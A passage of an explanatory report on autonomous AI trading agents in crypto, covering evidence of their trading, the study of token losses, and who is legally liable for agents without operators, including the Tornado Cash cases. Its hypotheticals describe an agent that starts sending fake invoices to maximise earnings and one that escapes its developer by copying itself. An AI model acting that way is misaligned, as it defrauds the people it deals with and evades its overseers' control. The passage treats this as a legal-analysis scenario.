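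Counts of registered agents are no more reliable. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public agent registry that launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and found that substantially fewer agents were genuinely in use than were registered. Robinhood reported in July that customers had opened nearly 100,000 accounts for AI agents, containing more than $100 million, or only about $1,000 each. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) points out that Robinhood's figures don't show how many accounts are active.

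*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* is the study behind the headline that most agent platforms show no clear evidence of autonomous trading. News coverage called it an IC3 paper, but only one of its three authors, Amy Zhao, is affiliated with IC3. The other two work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm. The paper came out in May, shortly before the survey, so it isn't a follow-up test of the survey's warning.

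The headline is based on far fewer projects than the 1,900 mentioned alongside it. The researchers classed 1,035 of those as investment agents, then chose ten prominent and varied ones to examine closely. Three of the ten actively traded with pooled money, two made passive investments such as depositing funds to earn interest, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Even for the three active traders, the researchers couldn't tell whether an agent or a person had started each transaction. They don't claim the ten are representative.

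The sums involved were small. In November 2025, two of the three active AI traders, Eliza and Alpha Arena, managed about $181,000 between them. The third, Axelrod, had never held more than $2,244, although people betting on the idea of an AI trader had once valued its token at $22.7 million in total.

The study followed 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens of 11 agent projects. Their combined gains peaked at more than $2.4 billion, but by the end of February 2026 they had a net loss of $191.7 million. That total is a poor guide to how a typical holder did, because one project, Aiccelerate DAO, had about 1% of the wallets but a net loss of roughly $166 million, calculated from the paper's averages. On every project, the median result was a small loss or close to zero.

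The winnings were even more concentrated. The top 1% of profitable wallets, 2,590 in all, made 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion. They made up fewer than three in every thousand wallets studied. About 62% of all the wallets lost money.

*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) objects that these loss figures describe a market in tokens, not the agents' own trading. The losses therefore aren't evidence that AI agents trade badly, let alone that they destabilise markets. The tokens fell 93% on average from their peaks, in a boom and bust that excitement about autonomous agents could produce even if no such agents existed. The data also come mostly from 2025. Barton and colleagues' study of thousands of accounts shows that agents were trading real money by early 2026, though still on a small scale.

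There is no well-documented case in 2026 of autonomous agents disrupting a crypto market by trading. The closest event is the fall in Zcash's price after a researcher used an AI model to find a flaw in its code. A person directed that search, but an agent could similarly cause a crash without trading, by finding a flaw that makes people doubt a currency.

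## Who is legally responsible for an agent without an operator

If an agent caused a crash by exposing a flaw in a currency, the people who lost money would look for somebody to sue. Allen and colleagues warn in subsection C-2.3.7 of the IC3 survey that the law might not hold anyone liable. Their argument is mainly about the rules for businesses that move money. It is weaker as a claim about the law in general, because someone who uses an agent to defraud people has committed fraud regardless of what financial regulators say about wallets.

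### Users, exchangers and administrators

The argument starts with 2013 guidance from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which enforces US rules against money laundering. FinCEN divided the people who deal in virtual currency into three groups. A user obtains it to buy goods or services. An exchanger is in the business of swapping it for ordinary money or for other virtual currency. An administrator is in the business of issuing a currency and can withdraw it from circulation. Exchangers and administrators generally count as money transmitters, so unlike users, they must register, keep records and report to the government.

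Allen and colleagues reason from there in four steps:

1. Because the rules cover businesses and leave out users, regulation applies mainly at the on-ramps and off-ramps, where people swap crypto for ordinary money.
2. An agent that holds its own keys and pays other agents directly doesn't pass through either.
3. When the authorities have pursued services that operate entirely in crypto, they have pursued the people running them.
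4. If no person directs an agent's transactions, it is unclear whom they could pursue.

They describe such an agent as sitting "inside that perimeter, not at its edge". Lawyers normally say an activity is inside the perimeter when the rules cover it. Here the phrase means almost the opposite, because the checks are at the border between crypto and ordinary money, which the agent never needs to cross.

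Allen and colleagues draw on a contrast between the "rule of code" and the "rule of law" from the legal scholars De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers. A court enforces its decisions by ordering people to act and punishing them if they refuse, but a smart contract carries out its instructions whether or not a court approves, and there may be no operator to punish.

Strictly, the user exemption belongs to whoever is behind the agent, because FinCEN defines a user as a person and an agent isn't one. The agent's activity also matters more than its type of wallet. FinCEN defines money transmission as accepting money, or something that substitutes for it, from one person and passing it on to another person or place "by any means". An agent that sells shipping advice for $5 and spends the $5 on its server is behaving like a user. If it charged importers a fee to forward their payments to shipping lines,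 it would be doing a money transmitter's work, even if it never used a bank.

### The Tornado Cash prosecutions

In 2019 FinCEN issued further guidance that classed mixers, the services that hide where crypto came from, as money transmitters. FinCEN exempted people who only supply anonymising software, reasoning that providing a tool is different from moving money. Under the guidance, the definition of a money transmitter could also apply to a program that runs on a blockchain, to its owners or operators, or to both. That wording could cover an AI agent, but a program can't be imprisoned, so in practice the authorities need a person to hold responsible.

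Tornado Cash is a mixer built from smart contracts on Ethereum. US authorities arrested Roman Storm, one of its three founders, in August 2023 and accused him of conspiring to launder money, to run an unlicensed money transmitting business and to violate sanctions. On 6 August 2025 a New York jury convicted him on the money transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two, which were more serious, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025). The conviction carries a maximum of five years in prison. Because the jury did not acquit him of the other charges, prosecutors could try him on them again.

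The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York set out its case in a press release, *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*. Much of it describes what the founders did besides writing code, including paying for infrastructure, promoting the service and taking out more than $12 million in profits. Storm also kept the service running when he knew that criminals were using it, including the thieves behind the Ronin hack, whom the FBI had publicly identified as North Korea's Lazarus Group.

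Allen and colleagues conclude that the legal argument depends on the work of maintaining a service, not on having written contracts that nobody can change. That is a fair reading of the prosecution's case, but the verdict doesn't settle the point, because juries don't give reasons and the prosecutors' list also included creating Tornado Cash's core features. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) treats the conviction as a warning that developers as well as operators should find out whether they need a licence.

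A Dutch court went further in the case of Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash developer. In May 2024 it convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. The judges reasoned that Tornado Cash worked as its makers had designed it, and that if Pertsev had wanted a way to act against abuse, he should have built one in. On this view, a developer who makes a program that nobody can control is still responsible for it, because the developer chose to make it that way.

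In a third case, the authorities had to prove who the operator was. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction for running another mixer, Bitcoin Fog. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the judges found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. Pseudonymity didn't protect him, but an agent's developer who never withdrew money would leave investigators less evidence.

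In all three mixer cases, people built or ran a service that did what they expected, so the cases give little guidance on who is responsible when an agent chooses a course of action that its developer never considered.

### Three developers and one fraud

Suppose a developer tells an agent to earn as much as it can by selling shipping advice. After a few months the agent starts sending fake invoices because they bring in more money, and it takes $50,000 from small companies. The rules on money transmission don't apply, because the agent hasn't moved money on anyone's behalf. The companies would have to rely on the ordinary law of fraud, negligence or defective products, and their chances would depend on what the developer did.

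**She kept the profits.** This developer pays for the server, can change the agent's instructions and receives its surplus every week. Her position is the closest to Storm's. If victims complained to her and she kept collecting the money, a prosecutor could argue that she knew what she was profiting from. If she didn't know, a criminal conviction would be much harder, but the companies could still sue her for failing to supervise the agent. The weekly payments to her wallet would help investigators find her.

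**A developer who released the agent and walked away** made no later decisions and received nothing. FinCEN's exception for software suppliers may not cover her, because she did more than write software. She also put the first money in the wallet, rented the first server and told the agent to earn as much as it could. A court could treat those acts as operating the agent, if only for a day, or find that she was careless to start something she couldn't stop. Under the Dutch judges' reasoning, the lack of an off switch would count against her. Her best protection is that investigators may never learn who she is. Qu and colleagues note that an agent released with its own wallet and little outside control is difficult to attribute to anyone.

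**The agent escaped.** This developer meant to keep control, so a crime that requires knowledge or intent would not fit his case well. The companies would have to show that he was careless, for example because he gave the agent broad permissions and no spending cap, or ignored signs that it was copying itself. He would be in a much better position if he warned the hosting companies once he discovered the copies. If he quietly kept the money the copies sent him, he would be in much the same position as the developer who kept the profits.

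The companies might also sue whoever made the language model. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability lawsuit against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The judge did not decide whether the developers were at fault, but treated the chatbot as a product with a maker, which avoids the question of whether an AI system itself can be responsible.

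That approach gets harder as an agent changes. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent that alters its strategies and copies itself may come to behave very differently from its original design. If a fourth-generation copy with rewritten code sent the fake invoices, the companies would struggle to show that a fault in the first version caused their loss.

### Holding developers and deployers liable

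The simplest remedy is to keep holding people responsible. The law currently attributes harm done by AI to those who develop, deploy or operate it. Lawmakers could make the rule stricter, so that whoever releases an agent pays for the damage it does, whether or not they were careless. Developers would then gain no legal advantage by giving up control of an agent, and would have a reason to build in an off switch.

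Qu and colleagues object that liability deters only people whom a court can identify and who care about being sued. Someone who releases an agent out of ideology or malice may not care, especially if releasing it costs little. Qu and colleagues expect regulation to reduce releases by people who obey the law, but not to prevent anonymous ones.

A strict rule could also make the wrong people liable. A volunteer might publish a harness that thousands of people use harmlessly and one person uses for fraud. If the rule covered everyone who contributed to an agent, the volunteer could end up paying more than the fraudster, who has disappeared. Limiting the rule to the person who deployed the agent would avoid this, but courts would again have to distinguish supplying software from running a service.

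### Treating the agent as a legal person

Another proposal is to make the agent itself legally responsible. A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued. Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited version of this status, without human-like rights. A court could fine an agent or order it to stop doing something, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond, a sum set aside to cover future claims. The purpose would be to give victims a defendant with assets when they can't find a person to sue.

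Qu and colleagues mainly worry that personhood would become a "liability shield". Suppose the developer who kept the profits emptied the agent's wallet every week, leaving $300 for running costs. If the agent alone were liable, the companies that lost $50,000 could recover at most $300. The developer would therefore have good reason to let the agent take risks.

One proposal is to grant the agent legal personhood, so that victims could sue it as well as the people behind it. Courts could freeze or seize the agent's funds, and people who materially enabled or benefited from its release would remain liable, especially if they had left out safeguards that the law required. This addresses developers who profit from an agent but does little about those who have vanished, because their victims could still claim only against the agent's wallet.

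Compulsory insurance could compensate victims when an agent's wallet is empty. An insurer would probably charge more to cover an agent with no spending cap or off switch, so developers would have a financial reason to include them. But someone has to buy the policy, and someone else has to check that it exists. A developer acting in bad faith would not buy one unless hosting companies refused uninsured agents.

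Legal personhood may also add little. A company obeys a court order partly because the court can punish its directors. An agent with nobody behind it has no directors, so an order against it would work only if a hosting company or a token issuer carried it out. US prosecutors can already bring civil forfeiture cases against property itself, without first convicting its owner, so they may be able to seize an agent's money without making it a legal person. Personhood might be more useful to private victims, who don't have that power.

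Allen and colleagues also mention programmable arbitration, an idea from the legal literature in which the procedure for settling a dispute is part of the software. For instance, an agent and its customer could place a deposit in a smart contract that pays whichever side an arbitrator favours. This might help a customer who received bad shipping advice, but it would not help the companies that paid fake invoices, because they never agreed to the arrangement and would have no deposit to claim.

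### Duties on hosts and token issuers

Lawmakers could instead put duties on the companies an agent depends on. Hosting companies and stablecoin issuers have addresses and assets, so a court can find them. The law could require a host to identify its customers, or to shut down an agent promptly once it has good evidence of harm. Qu and colleagues favour preventive measures of this general kind because an agent that moves between countries is difficult to regulate directly. These duties would also burden harmless customers, and would not reach agents running on hijacked machines or in countries without such rules.

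The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, created federal rules for stablecoin issuers, and regulators spent part of 2026 working out the details. *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, a list kept by NASCUS, an association of credit union supervisors, includes a May proposal on countering illicit finance and a July proposal on how issuers should identify their customers.

On 5 October 2026, however, FinCEN (2026) withdrew two older proposals. One would have required financial institutions to keep records, verify information and file reports on certain transactions involving self-held wallets, and the other would have imposed a special measure against crypto mixing. FinCEN attributed the decision to the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda and its efforts to make digital asset rules "fit-for-purpose".

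These measures are about wallets, mixers and issuers rather than AI agents, but they affect how easily an agent could keep its money out of reach. The withdrawn wallet rule would have covered an agent's dealings with a bank or an exchange, but not direct payments between two agents, the case that most concerns Allen and colleagues. Customer checks by stablecoin issuers could also miss agents. An agent that sells shipping advice gets its USDC from importers and never has to deal with Circle, the issuer, so the checks would apply to it only if the final rules cover stablecoin holders as well as those who buy from the issuer.
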